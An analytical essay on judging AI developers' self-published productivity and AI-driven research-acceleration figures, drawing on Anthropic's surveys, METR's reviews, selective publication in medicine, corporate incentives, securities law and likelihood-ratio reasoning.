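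Another researcher gave METR an example of how a speedup can be larger than the gain in value. Writing the code to test an idea used to take one or two days, so staff skipped some experiments. With AI, they now try far more of them. If the code for such an experiment now takes an hour, the researcher writes it 8 to 16 times faster. But the same researcher had decided that the experiment wasn't worth two days of work. It may also have to wait for a training run, and it may find nothing.

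Both figures could still be roughly right. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster AI would have to make researchers to double the pace at which models improve. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Like Greenblatt, Cotra allows for larger training runs and for the computing power that experiments need. Algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and if labour and computing power matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of that. Allowing for some uncertainty about the size and cause of the speedup, Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9 times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the requirement to perhaps 10 times, close to what the staff reported.

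That agreement is weaker support for the poll than it looks. METR's team said that a pace of 1.3 times or 3 times the old one wouldn't have surprised it either. With algorithms responsible for two thirds of progress, as Greenblatt assumes, and Cotra's square for labour, the gain in labour that would explain a given pace is

((3 × pace − 1) / 2)².

Doubling the pace then requires researchers to be 6.3 times as fast, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. Increasing it to 1.3 times requires them to be 2.1 times as fast, and tripling it requires them to be 16 times as fast. These figures assume that AI is the only cause of the increase. METR roughly estimates that AI accounts for 80% of it, in which case doubling the pace requires researchers to be 4.8 times as fast.

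The staff and Cotra may not mean the same thing by "faster", either. Cotra's tenfold gain is equivalent to researchers thinking, reading, talking and typing ten times as fast. Redwood Research suggested a similar reading of the March poll, under which Anthropic would consider it an even trade to lose its AI tools and have its technical staff fit four hours of work into every hour. Probably few respondents had that trade in mind when they clicked on an emoji. If they meant only that they were faster at the tasks they give to AI, and those tasks used to fill half their week, a twelvefold gain would get them through their old work 1.8 times as fast.

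## Look for what was left out

In October 2026 Anthropic's staff thought AI made them about 12 times as fast, while METR judged that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Outsiders can ask why these numbers differ only if they have both, and a developer that studies its own staff decides which numbers outsiders get.

A developer can mislead readers by leaving things out, without publishing anything false. It may withhold an entire study, or collect several measures and choose which one to headline after seeing the results. It may also round or word a result to favor one conclusion, or replace one measure with another in its next publication.

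### Choosing the best of five

Suppose AI has raised output at a company by 20%. The company measures the gain in five ways: merged requests, lines of code, closed support tickets, a staff survey and managers' ratings. None of the measures is biased, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If the company lined up the results from lowest to highest, they would on average be about 3%, 13%, 20%, 27% and 37%. It publishes the highest:

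expected headline = 20 + 1.163 × 15 ≈ 37%.

On average, the largest of five random draws from a bell curve lies 1.163 standard deviations above the middle. With two measures to choose from, the headline figure would average 28%, and with ten, 43%. The highest of five measures falls below the true gain only if all five errors are negative, which happens one time in 32.

The calculation assumes independent errors, but a busy quarter would raise several of the counts together. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the headline figure averages 32% instead of 37%.

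The highest of five independent results also varies less than a single measure does, with a standard deviation of about 10 points instead of 15. If several companies each published their best measure, their figures would cluster around roughly 37%, and more tightly than if each had picked one measure in advance. Similar headline figures from different developers are therefore weak evidence that the figures are accurate.

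Holding back whole studies has much the same effect. If the company ran a separate study in each of many departments, with the same true gain and the same error, and released only the studies that found a gain of 30% or more, it would release about a quarter of them, and the average gain in those studies would be 39%.

If a company published all five measures, readers could average them. The average would be 20%, with a standard deviation of less than 7 points, which is a fairly good estimate from the same data as the misleading headline.

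The choice of analysis can matter as much as the choice of measure. When METR compared the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models over time, its main analysis found that they were rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. METR also published results under other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks. Brinsa reports that these ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that METR thought most of the assumptions fitted the data about equally well. An analyst who wanted a headline could have reported only the highest or lowest figure. Readers couldn't have learned from the confidence interval how much the choice mattered, because METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score.

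### Just under two

The wording of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report made a figure look smaller. Anthropic had to judge whether it had reached its early-warning threshold, a doubling in the pace of progress with AI as a plausible cause. According to Cotra, the baseline is the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much.

In the public version of its report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Press coverage, including Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), repeated this in much the same form. Anthropic had also given METR a private version, in which the central estimate was just below 2, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures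 from the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence fairly stated Anthropic's best guess, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3, and it left out the odds. Suppose, for illustration, that the central estimate was 1.95 and that Anthropic saw a 40% chance of the true figure being higher. Very little of that 40% would fall between 1.95 and 2, so the chance that the company had already passed 2 would be about one in three, which few readers of "not yet by a factor of 2" would have guessed.

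METR published its review on November 5, about 12 weeks after the report. Cotra notes that Anthropic stated in its stock-market filing the same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks the company had already crossed it.

Anthropic had given the public some warning. It admitted in the August report that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, as SiliconANGLE reported. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on the scope of its redactions, so readers could tell that something was missing. The discrepancy became public only because Anthropic let METR read the private version and write about it, though the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in the wider assessment. The public wording concealed how close Anthropic was to its own threshold, but not a danger that METR had seen, since METR agreed that the catastrophic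 risk was low.

Two months before the report, Anthropic published an essay about progress that led with the eightfold rise in code, a figure it called an overstatement. The report, which was about risk, gave a bound that sounded too low. A reader who marks down every number from a developer would have adjusted that bound in the wrong direction.

Material that a developer withholds can also support its case. For its February 2026 report, Anthropic privately showed METR some benchmark results, an analysis of how staff used Claude Opus 4.6, and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found that this material provided meaningful additional evidence of lower risk. Including more of it in the report would have strengthened Anthropic's public case.

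### When the measure changes

In December 2025 Anthropic supported its staff survey with a 67% rise in merged pull requests. In June 2026 it led with lines of code, and in October it reported commits. Changing measures like this can make a productivity gain appear to grow when it hasn't. Among the GitHub developers whom Demirer and colleagues studied, agents that work alongside a programmer raised pull requests by 65% but lines of code by 741%. If a company reported pull requests one year and lines of code the next, its gain could appear to grow elevenfold.

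This objection doesn't apply to Anthropic's June figure. Its essay charts the code contributed per person for every quarter from spring 2021, so readers can look up the line count for the period when the company was citing merged requests. The eightfold rise is therefore a real rise in lines of code, though it doesn't show how valuable those lines are.

Anthropic has also changed the question it asks about safety. In February it relied on whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. In August it published an updated threshold for automated research and discussed whether progress had doubled. So a reader can't compare the two reports to see how much the risk has changed.

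The newer question is better here because it covers partial automation, which METR (2026) had found missing from the February argument. A developer shouldn't keep a poor measure just for continuity, but it can report the old and new measures together once so that readers can connect them.

### What medicine found when it counted

Nobody outside the AI companies has a list of their internal studies, so nobody can count the ones they never released. For some medicines such a list exists, because drug companies have to submit their trials to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they apply to sell a drug. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what had appeared in journals:

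| FDA's judgement of the result | Trials | Published in line with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A reader of the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) looked positive, but the FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive. For the 11 trials in the fourth column, the methods in the journal articles appeared to differ from those the companies had specified in advance. Overall, the published trials made the drugs' effect look 32% larger than it was in the FDA's data. The drugs did work better than a placebo, so selection had exaggerated a real benefit.

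Larger reviews can't count missing trials in this way, but they can compare sponsored research with the rest. The best known is a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. It drew on 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The reviewers found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that a product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. Yet the sponsored studies did at least as well on standard checks of how researchers had run them, so a reader who inspected only the design would have missed whatever caused the difference.

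Among prominent clinical trials with some industry funding, those funded entirely by industry have favourable results more often. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 such trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that industry alone paid for and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Publishing the full protocol (the plan of the trial) made no clear difference, with favourable results in 90% of trials with a published protocol and 84% of those without. A protocol helps only if somebody compares it with the paper, as Turner and colleagues did. Researchers made their data available for only five of the 409 trials.

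The pattern appears in nutrition research as well as drug research. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of research on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 intervention studies funded only by industry reached an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19. If funding had made no difference, the chance of all seven unfavourable results being among those 19 would have been less than 1%.

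A reader can't use these results to work out how much to subtract from an AI developer's figure. Sponsored trials may get favorable results partly because companies test products they already have reason to believe in, which isn't a bias in the trial. The 32% comes from one class of drug, and a study of staff productivity has little in common with a drug trial. Drug companies also always want their products to look effective, whereas an AI developer sometimes benefits from a low figure.

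AI developers have more room for selective reporting than drug companies did, though that isn't evidence of how much they have used it. A drug trial usually has a protocol, a main outcome fixed in advance, a regulator and often some academic authors, yet selective reporting still happened. Even in drug trials, the sponsor tends to hold the data. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials from *The Lancet* and found only one in which academic authors had entered the data without the sponsor or a contractor. In a self-published productivity study, the developer holds all the data, and there is usually no public protocol to compare with the result.

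### The economists who left OpenAI

The most direct allegation of selective publishing at an AI developer concerns OpenAI. In December 2025 WIRED reported that the company had become more guarded about releasing research on the possible economic harms of AI. WIRED cited four people familiar with the matter, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*. At least two members of the economic research team had resigned. One of them, Tom Cunningham, had concluded that publishing high-quality research had become difficult, and described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a de facto advocacy arm, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

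OpenAI replied that its economists still publish rigorous analysis. It also said it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's work to cover how people use AI, its benefits and its effects on society. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote in a memo that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems. The reply and the allegation could both be true, since a company can publish sound research and still hold back results it dislikes.

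A later account is more specific but harder to check. Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, relays claims by anonymous sources that Chris Lehane, whom Saunders calls OpenAI's lobbyist, killed or sidelined several research projects. They included work on AI's environmental effects, the gap between men's and women's use of ChatGPT, and long-run economic forecasts. Saunders points out that this was the only anonymously sourced claim in an article that otherwise mostly named its sources.

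None of this concerns how productive OpenAI's own staff are, and it isn't clear whether such selection would raise or lower a productivity figure. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* gives the number of jobs that AI might replace as an example of a sensitive finding. A study that predicted heavy job losses would be bad publicity, but it would also imply that AI does a great deal of useful work, so a company that withheld it might be hiding evidence of a large productivity gain.

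Cunningham now works at METR, which has produced much of the outside evidence on developers' claims. Readers may want to know this, although the reliability of METR's published work depends on its methods.

### Unwelcome results that developers published

AI developers do publish some results that make their products look bad. In January 2026 Anthropic, which sells Claude, released a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, in which 52 mostly junior programmers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The AI group finished the programming task about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Anthropic's later trial with social scientists found no increase in finished papers after six months.

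Anthropic has also volunteered awkward facts about itself. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of the company's risk reports but came to value them because they contain alarming information it didn't have to disclose. This judgement was conditional on Anthropic not "silently omitting the worst of it".

These examples show that a developer does publish some unflattering results. They don't show what share it publishes, because the number of unpublished ones is unknown. The two trials also studied people outside the company, and it is easier for a company to publish that novices learn less with AI than that its own engineers have gained little from it.

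### Signs a reader can check

A good first check is whether the developer published its questionnaire. Anthropic did for its 2025 survey, so readers can see that the top answer was an open-ended "more than 100%". It didn't for its survey on Claude Opus 4.6, and outsiders learned only from METR that the lowest answer covered every probability below 50%. Without the questionnaire's wording, readers can't tell what "none of the participants believed" means.

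Missing denominators are easy to spot. An average from a Slack poll means little unless the company says how many people voted and how many could have. If the result comes from "many teams", the reader needs to know how many teams there are in total and what happened on the others.

Phrases such as "over 80%" and "not yet by a factor of 2" give only a limit, though the company must have had an estimate. Readers can ask for that estimate and its range. They can also ask for figures from earlier periods, because a comparison that starts in a slow period makes later results look better. A company that reports its third quarter should be able to supply the second. Brinsa mentions that a relatively slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 may have made even METR's measured acceleration look larger than it was.

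Developers sometimes correct a document after publishing it, which is proper, but the corrected version may not show what was wrong. METR therefore published two reviews of Anthropic's February report, one of the text as it stood and one that anticipated the changes, and recommends the first. Readers of other reports can save a copy on the day of release.

Finally, a study is harder to suppress if people know about it beforehand. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review of the February report, but it allowed METR to say publicly that the review was under way, so people could have noticed a veto. Readers can also spot omissions by keeping a note of what a developer has promised to measure. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic proposed tracking human oversight and the use of computing power as well as the share of research that AI performs. If its next update covers only that share,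 readers can ask about the other two.

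## Weigh the developer's incentives

An AI developer can gain from a high productivity figure or a low one, depending on who reads it. A customer considering a coding tool wants to hear that it saves a lot of time. A safety reviewer who hears that AI has doubled the pace of research may conclude that the developer needs stricter precautions. It helps to find out whom the developer wrote a figure for before adjusting it down or up.

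### Who gains from a high figure

Anthropic sells the coding tool its engineers use. PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI*, a 2026 note for investors, put Claude Code's recurring revenue at $2.5 billion a year. It also cited the 80% share of code and the eightfold rise as the strongest internal validation. Those two figures came from Anthropic's June essay on the risks of AI that builds itself. A developer's figures can reach buyers and investors even if it wrote them for a different audience.

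The sums at stake are large. On November 18, Anthropic (2026) priced its offering of about 956 million shares at $83 each, so a price 1% higher would have raised roughly $790 million more before fees. The company also has about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, and investors have to believe the company will grow fast enough to pay it.

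Recruitment probably adds to the pressure, since good researchers can choose where they work and may prefer the lab that seems furthest ahead. Even an alarming figure might help a company. Nolan reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of using talk of safety to win regulations that would slow its rivals. Anthropic rejects the accusation.

### Who gains from a low figure

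Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing the risks of its models, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Progress meets the threshold roughly when AI has doubled the pace at which the company's models improve. Reaching it triggers extra safety rules, which take time and money to follow, so an estimate just below a doubling is convenient for the company.

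The word "attributable" leaves room for judgement. Suppose the models now improve 2.2 times as fast as they used to. AI has raised the pace to 1.96 times the old one if it accounts for 80% of the increase, and to 2.02 times if it accounts for 85%. Nobody can measure AI's share that precisely, so a company could stay under the threshold without falsifying anything.

A company can also change its policy. According to Nolan, Anthropic overhauled its own in February 2026 and dropped a promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that stopping alone while competitors carried on "wouldn't actually help anyone". Looser rules can make a company's figures more trustworthy, because it has less reason to measure low when crossing a threshold has few consequences. Strict rules protect the public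 better if the company applies them honestly, but they also give it a stronger motive to apply them dishonestly.

Developers also want to hide their progress from rivals. When METR assessed Anthropic in October, the company said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions removed much of the evidence, though METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk freely. Withholding evidence is better than reporting falsely low results, but it makes true results harder to check.

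### What Anthropic told different readers in 2026

In April, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Mythos Preview that AI was still well short of doubling the pace of progress. In June, it published the eightfold rise in code. In August, it said its research had "not yet" accelerated by a factor of 2, and in the autumn it had to describe itself to investors.

Anthropic did so in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26. The French trade publication LeMagIT put a productivity figure in the headline of its report on the filing, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), which means Claude now writes 90% of its own code. *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), an article from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, highlights revenue per employee, which rose from $1.4 million in September 2025 to more than $6.6 million a year later.

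That is a rise of about 4.7 times, but revenue per employee is a poor measure of what AI does for the staff, because it rises when customers want more of the product, however the employees work. It also ignores the cost of computing. Rijo reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters, while an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million, mainly because of $5 billion of expensive short-term computing and $2 billion of charges for matching staff donations.

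In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as making "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve itself, the core of the business plan. On this reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't close the loop, so investors should welcome the same acceleration that the safety policy treats as a hazard. Mowshowitz also thinks the prospectus plays down the danger considerably to make Anthropic sound like a normal company.

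The risks section of a prospectus, however, creates a different incentive. Investors can hardly sue over a danger they were warned about, so lawyers tend to list every risk they can. The statement that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold comes from that section, in an amendment that Rijo dates to November 2. METR published its assessment three days later. Anthropic had the right to redact that assessment, so it presumably knew roughly what it would say, which may have encouraged it to add the warning.

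| 2026 | Document | Main readers | Statement | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview system card | Safety specialists | Well short of double | Pace of progress due to AI |
| June | Essay | Public and policymakers | 8 times | Lines of code per engineer |
| August | Risk report | Safety specialists | "Not yet" double | Pace of research |
| October | Prospectus | Investors | 4.7 times in a year | Revenue per employee |
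| November | Amended prospectus, risk section | Investors | "May imminently meet" the definition | Pace of progress due to AI |

These statements can all be true. By the conversions described earlier, eight times as much code might make models improve only about 1.5 times as fast. A company could also be well short of a doubling in April and close to one in November.

The choice of quantity still matters, because few people read all five documents. Suppose Anthropic had opened the June essay with "AI has not yet doubled our pace of progress" and the system card with "our researchers produce four times as much". The facts would have been the same, but policymakers would have been calmer and safety specialists more worried. Readers can guard against this by asking for the quantity that the developer gave to the other audience.

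### Google's two figures

On an earnings call in October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. By the April 2025 call, the share was well over 30%. That June, on Lex Fridman's podcast, Pichai called engineering velocity the more important measure and estimated that AI had raised it by 10%.

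If coding were an engineer's whole job and the AI's 30% of the code took no human time, engineers would work about 43% faster. The real gain was much smaller, presumably because engineers had to check the AI's code and spend much of the week on other things. Pichai gave the lower figure on a public podcast, but a financial analyst who followed only those two calls would have heard a number three times as large, for the AI's share of the code, which matters less than the gain in speed.

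The 10% figure is the more believable of the two as a guide to productivity, because Google sells AI coding tools and had no obvious reason to volunteer such a modest gain.

### What the law can reach

US securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about important facts, whether with false statements or half-truths. It is especially strict about prospectuses. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue the company over a material error without proving that it meant to deceive them. A number in a prospectus therefore deserves more trust than the same number in a blog post. Still, a regulator has not necessarily checked it. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus states that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the contents.

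The SEC does act against some exaggerated claims about AI. In January 2025 it settled a case against Presto Automation, a listed company that sold restaurants an AI system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order-takers, but the SEC found that the vast majority of orders needed human help. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. It paid no fine, partly because it was in financial trouble.

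Like many developers' claims, Presto's was about the share of work done by AI, but the company's own operations contradicted it. A developer that counts its lines of code correctly and reports an eightfold rise, by contrast, has said nothing false, even if the lines are worth little.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects a company to have a reasonable basis for any factual claim before advertising it. In April 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said the detector was 53% accurate in tests on general text. A developer that promised customers a 50% productivity gain would likewise need evidence about customers, and a survey of its own engineers probably wouldn't be enough.

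Neither set of rules covers the most common problem, a true figure that measures something other than what the reader cares about. Companies also have considerable freedom to give opinions. "We believe our engineers are far more productive" is hard to prove false if the company sincerely believes it, although it can still mislead if the company hides facts that undercut it. Companies generally don't have to publish unflattering studies either. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence doesn't breach the main anti-fraud rule, which covers an omission only if it makes something the company did say misleading. Advertising rules don't cover modest claims. Securities law might cover a low estimate of acceleration if it hid a serious risk from investors, but a court would have to decide whether 1.9 was an honest estimate of something that may have been 2.1.

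### What an incentive proves

If a company would announce that AI had made its staff much faster whether or not this was true, the announcement should barely change what readers believe. A company with a very good coding tool has just as much reason to boast as a company with a bad one, so some critics are wrong to treat the motive as evidence that the claim is false.

A reader who dismissed Anthropic's talk of acceleration as sales material would have been wrong, because METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

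Because developers have incentives in both directions, a critic can explain away any number. The critic can say that Anthropic reported a gain of 8 times to impress investors, or a gain of less than 2 times to avoid its own safety rules. An explanation that fits every figure is no use for judging a particular one. It is better to decide which direction the incentives favor before looking at the number, based on the type of document and its likely readers. A high figure on a product page or a low one in a safety report then deserves less weight, while a high figure in a safety report deserves more.

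American courts use a similar idea. They normally exclude second-hand statements, but can make an exception if the speaker is unavailable and the statement was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. Few of Anthropic's awkward statements would pass that test. Its warning that the eightfold figure was an overstatement did it very little harm, and may have made the rest of the essay more persuasive. The company also promotes itself partly as candid about danger, so even an alarming disclosure can help its reputation.

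Its call for a slower pace of AI development is harder to judge. A pause would be very expensive for a company with Anthropic's commitments, which suggests the call is sincere. But Anthropic expects to slow down only if other leading developers verifiably do the same, and Nolan thought it unlikely that they would agree. Anthropic has a serious argument that a lone pause would mostly change who is in front, but the condition still means the offer is likely to cost Anthropic much less.

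The essay came out three days after Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft filing, and Nolan reports that some observers suspected hype. The timing is weak evidence of hype, because a company that spends most of a year preparing to list its shares will publish nearly everything close to some step in the process.

Anthropic's most credible statement is its private admission to METR in August that it might already have crossed its own threshold. It had little to gain by telling an outside reviewer this, and it then let METR publish the admission two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading.

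## Decide how much a published figure should change your estimate

Anthropic's private admission that it might have crossed its threshold was strong evidence because a company well short of the threshold would have been unlikely to make it. A reader can put any published figure to the same test, by comparing how probable the figure would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. Statisticians call the result the *likelihood ratio*:

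likelihood ratio = chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false.

A ratio of 1 means that the evidence should change nobody's mind, however many people took part in the study. To use the ratio, a reader needs a starting estimate in the form of odds, which are the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 50% chance is odds of 1, and an 80% chance is odds of 4. Then

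new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

### A worked example

Suppose a reader thinks that researcher uplift at a company is equally likely to be large (at least 2) or small (below 2). The company then publishes a favourable staff survey. The reader guesses that a survey would be favourable 90% of the time if uplift were large and 60% of the time if it were small, since people who like a tool tend to overrate it. The survey therefore multiplies the odds that uplift is large by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which raises the reader's estimate from 50% to 60%.

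A favourable randomised trial would change the reader's estimate much more than the survey. Suppose the trial has an 80% chance of a favourable result if uplift is large and a 10% chance if it is small. A favourable result is then 8 times as likely if uplift is large, which raises the estimated probability of a large uplift from 50% to 89%. The trial is stronger evidence than the survey because it rarely gives a favourable result when uplift is small, even though it is slightly more likely to miss a large uplift.

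Now suppose the company could run five such trials, with independent errors, and publish only a favourable one. The chance of getting at least one favourable result is 1 − 0.2⁵, or nearly 100%, if uplift is large, and 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, if it is small. The ratio falls to about 2.4 and the estimate to 71%. A reader who studied only the published trial's methods would still estimate 89%, because that trial may be flawless.

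| Evidence | Chance if uplift is large | Chance if uplift is small | Likelihood ratio | Estimate, starting from 50% | Estimate, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable survey | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% | 27% |
| Favourable trial | 80% | 10% | 8 | 89% | 67% |
| Favourable trial, best of five | Nearly 100% | 41% | 2.4 | 71% | 38% |
| Unfavourable survey | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 20% | 6% |

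The bottom row shows that a weak method can produce strong evidence when its result goes against its usual bias. A favourable survey barely changes the reader's estimate, but an unfavourable one lowers it from 50% to 20%, about as far as an unfavourable trial would.

Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the result depends heavily on the chance of a favourable survey when uplift is small. If that chance were 80% instead of 60%, the reader's estimate after seeing the survey would be only 53%. If it were 30%, the estimate would be 75%. Most of the checks in the earlier sections help the reader judge this chance, because volunteers, named questionnaires and unpublished results all make a company with a small uplift more likely to end up with an impressive figure.

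### Several surveys with the same bias

Multiplying the ratios from several surveys is right only if the surveys' errors are independent, and the errors in surveys of the same staff probably aren't. If three surveys at the company all came out favourably, multiplying their ratios would give 1.5³, or about 3.4, and an estimate of 77%, which is probably too high.

Suppose there is an even chance that the company's staff habitually overrate AI, in which case every survey comes out favourably whatever the truth. If they don't have that habit, a survey comes out favourably 80% of the time when uplift is large and 20% of the time when it is small. A single survey then has exactly the same chances as before, 90% and 60%. For three favourable surveys, the ratio is

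(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8³) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2³) = 0.756 / 0.504 = 1.5,

so the reader stays at 60%, as if there had been only one survey. With five, the ratio drops to 1.3 and the estimate to 57%. The longer the surveys agree, the more likely it is that the staff would have given those answers anyway.

Evidence adds much more when its weaknesses differ from those of the evidence you already have. The enthusiasm that inflates survey answers, for example, has no effect on a benchmark score. If a survey, a count of code and a test of the company's models each had a ratio of 1.5, and their errors were unrelated, the three together would take the reader to 77%. METR makes a similar case for combining methods, because benchmarks are standardised but may overstate what models can do in practice, trials are well controlled but expensive, and usage data is plentiful but suffers from selection effects.

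Pooling many studies doesn't remove a bias that they share. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of AI coding assistants and found a moderate average gain of 0.33 standard deviations. The gain was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, which tend to use short, well-defined tasks, but only 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and these last two were not clearly different from zero. Studies at higher risk of bias averaged 0.50 and the others 0.08, though with so few studies that gap could be due to chance. Adding ten more laboratory experiments would have made the average look more precise without making it a better estimate of the gain in a company.

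Forecasts can share inputs in the same way. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used several methods to estimate when AI might be able to replace a company's human researchers, and most of them pointed to 2027 or 2028. Two of the methods draw on staff reports of how much AI raises their own productivity, so an error in those reports would affect both. Agreement between those two is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

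### What a developer's own study can establish

The likelihood ratio depends on the claim as well as the study. Anthropic's 2025 survey may have a ratio of 1.5 for the claim that uplift was large, but the ratio is far higher for the claim that engineers there often used Claude to fix bugs, because they would be very unlikely to report this if it weren't true.

Self-published studies are good evidence of which tasks staff hand over to AI. People know what they asked an AI model to do last week without having to imagine a week without AI, and logs can confirm their answers.

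These studies can also show change if the developer repeats the same question. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland belongs to, notes that the coding uplift Anthropic's staff reported rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months. The gain therefore rose twelvefold, from 25% to 300%. The forecasters think that staff probably exaggerate, but point out that a constant bias wouldn't explain the growth. If people always report double their true gain, the true gain still rose twelvefold, from 12.5% to 150%.

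The argument is sound, but it doesn't apply well to Anthropic's surveys, because the company didn't ask the same people the same question each time. METR used the same wording to ask its respondents about past, present and future gains in value. The median was 2 times for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would show how accurate their forecasts were.

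A developer's staff are also well placed to find out where the tools fail. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview has a section of examples where the model fell short of the company's own researchers. A specific failure is easier to assess than an average because a specialist can judge how serious the mistake was. But examples don't show how often a model fails, and a developer has a reason to pick serious failures for a safety document.

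A self-published study can show that a gain is possible. If one team used AI to finish a migration in a week and outsiders can inspect the result, other firms learn that such work can be done that fast, even if the team was unusually skilled.

Estimates of the size of the gain vary widely. METR's respondents reported median gains of 1.4, 2 or 3 times for the same month, depending on the question. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, found that users and vendors reported the largest gains and independent measurements showed the smallest, with about 70 percentage points between the extremes. According to the review, bias can't account for the whole gap, because the studies also differ in ways other than rigour.

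Self-published studies are even weaker evidence of what caused a gain, because staff can't easily separate AI's contribution from everything else that changed at the company.

### The case against heavy discounting

A sceptic who gives every self-published figure a ratio near 1 will ignore the people with the best information. Anthropic based its February 2026 risk report partly on internal research tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, and no outsider could have reproduced either. Developers also see their unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that anyone who looked only at released models could have seen a single jump at Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. The unreleased models made that reading untenable. (RSI is recursive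 self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

Independent research also arrives late. Maier and colleagues published in May 2026, but their search stopped at 2025, and the most common tool in the productivity studies they found was GitHub Copilot. A programmer who took part in METR's 2025 trial thought it would be a mistake to cite the result even three months later (*I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*). The delay may explain part of the gap between surveys and experiments. As METR points out, most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the relevant surveys from 2025 or later, when the models were much better. Trials may also become more expensive, because the tasks that people must do without AI take increasingly longer than they would with it.

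The events of 2026 are the best argument against the sceptics. Redwood Research reduced the fourfold figure from Anthropic's March poll to about 1.55. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year, while Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5 times or more in a system card that autumn. Then METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this implies an AI speedup of 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that speedup by November. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people hadn't expected this, since the developers had been saying much the same thing all along.

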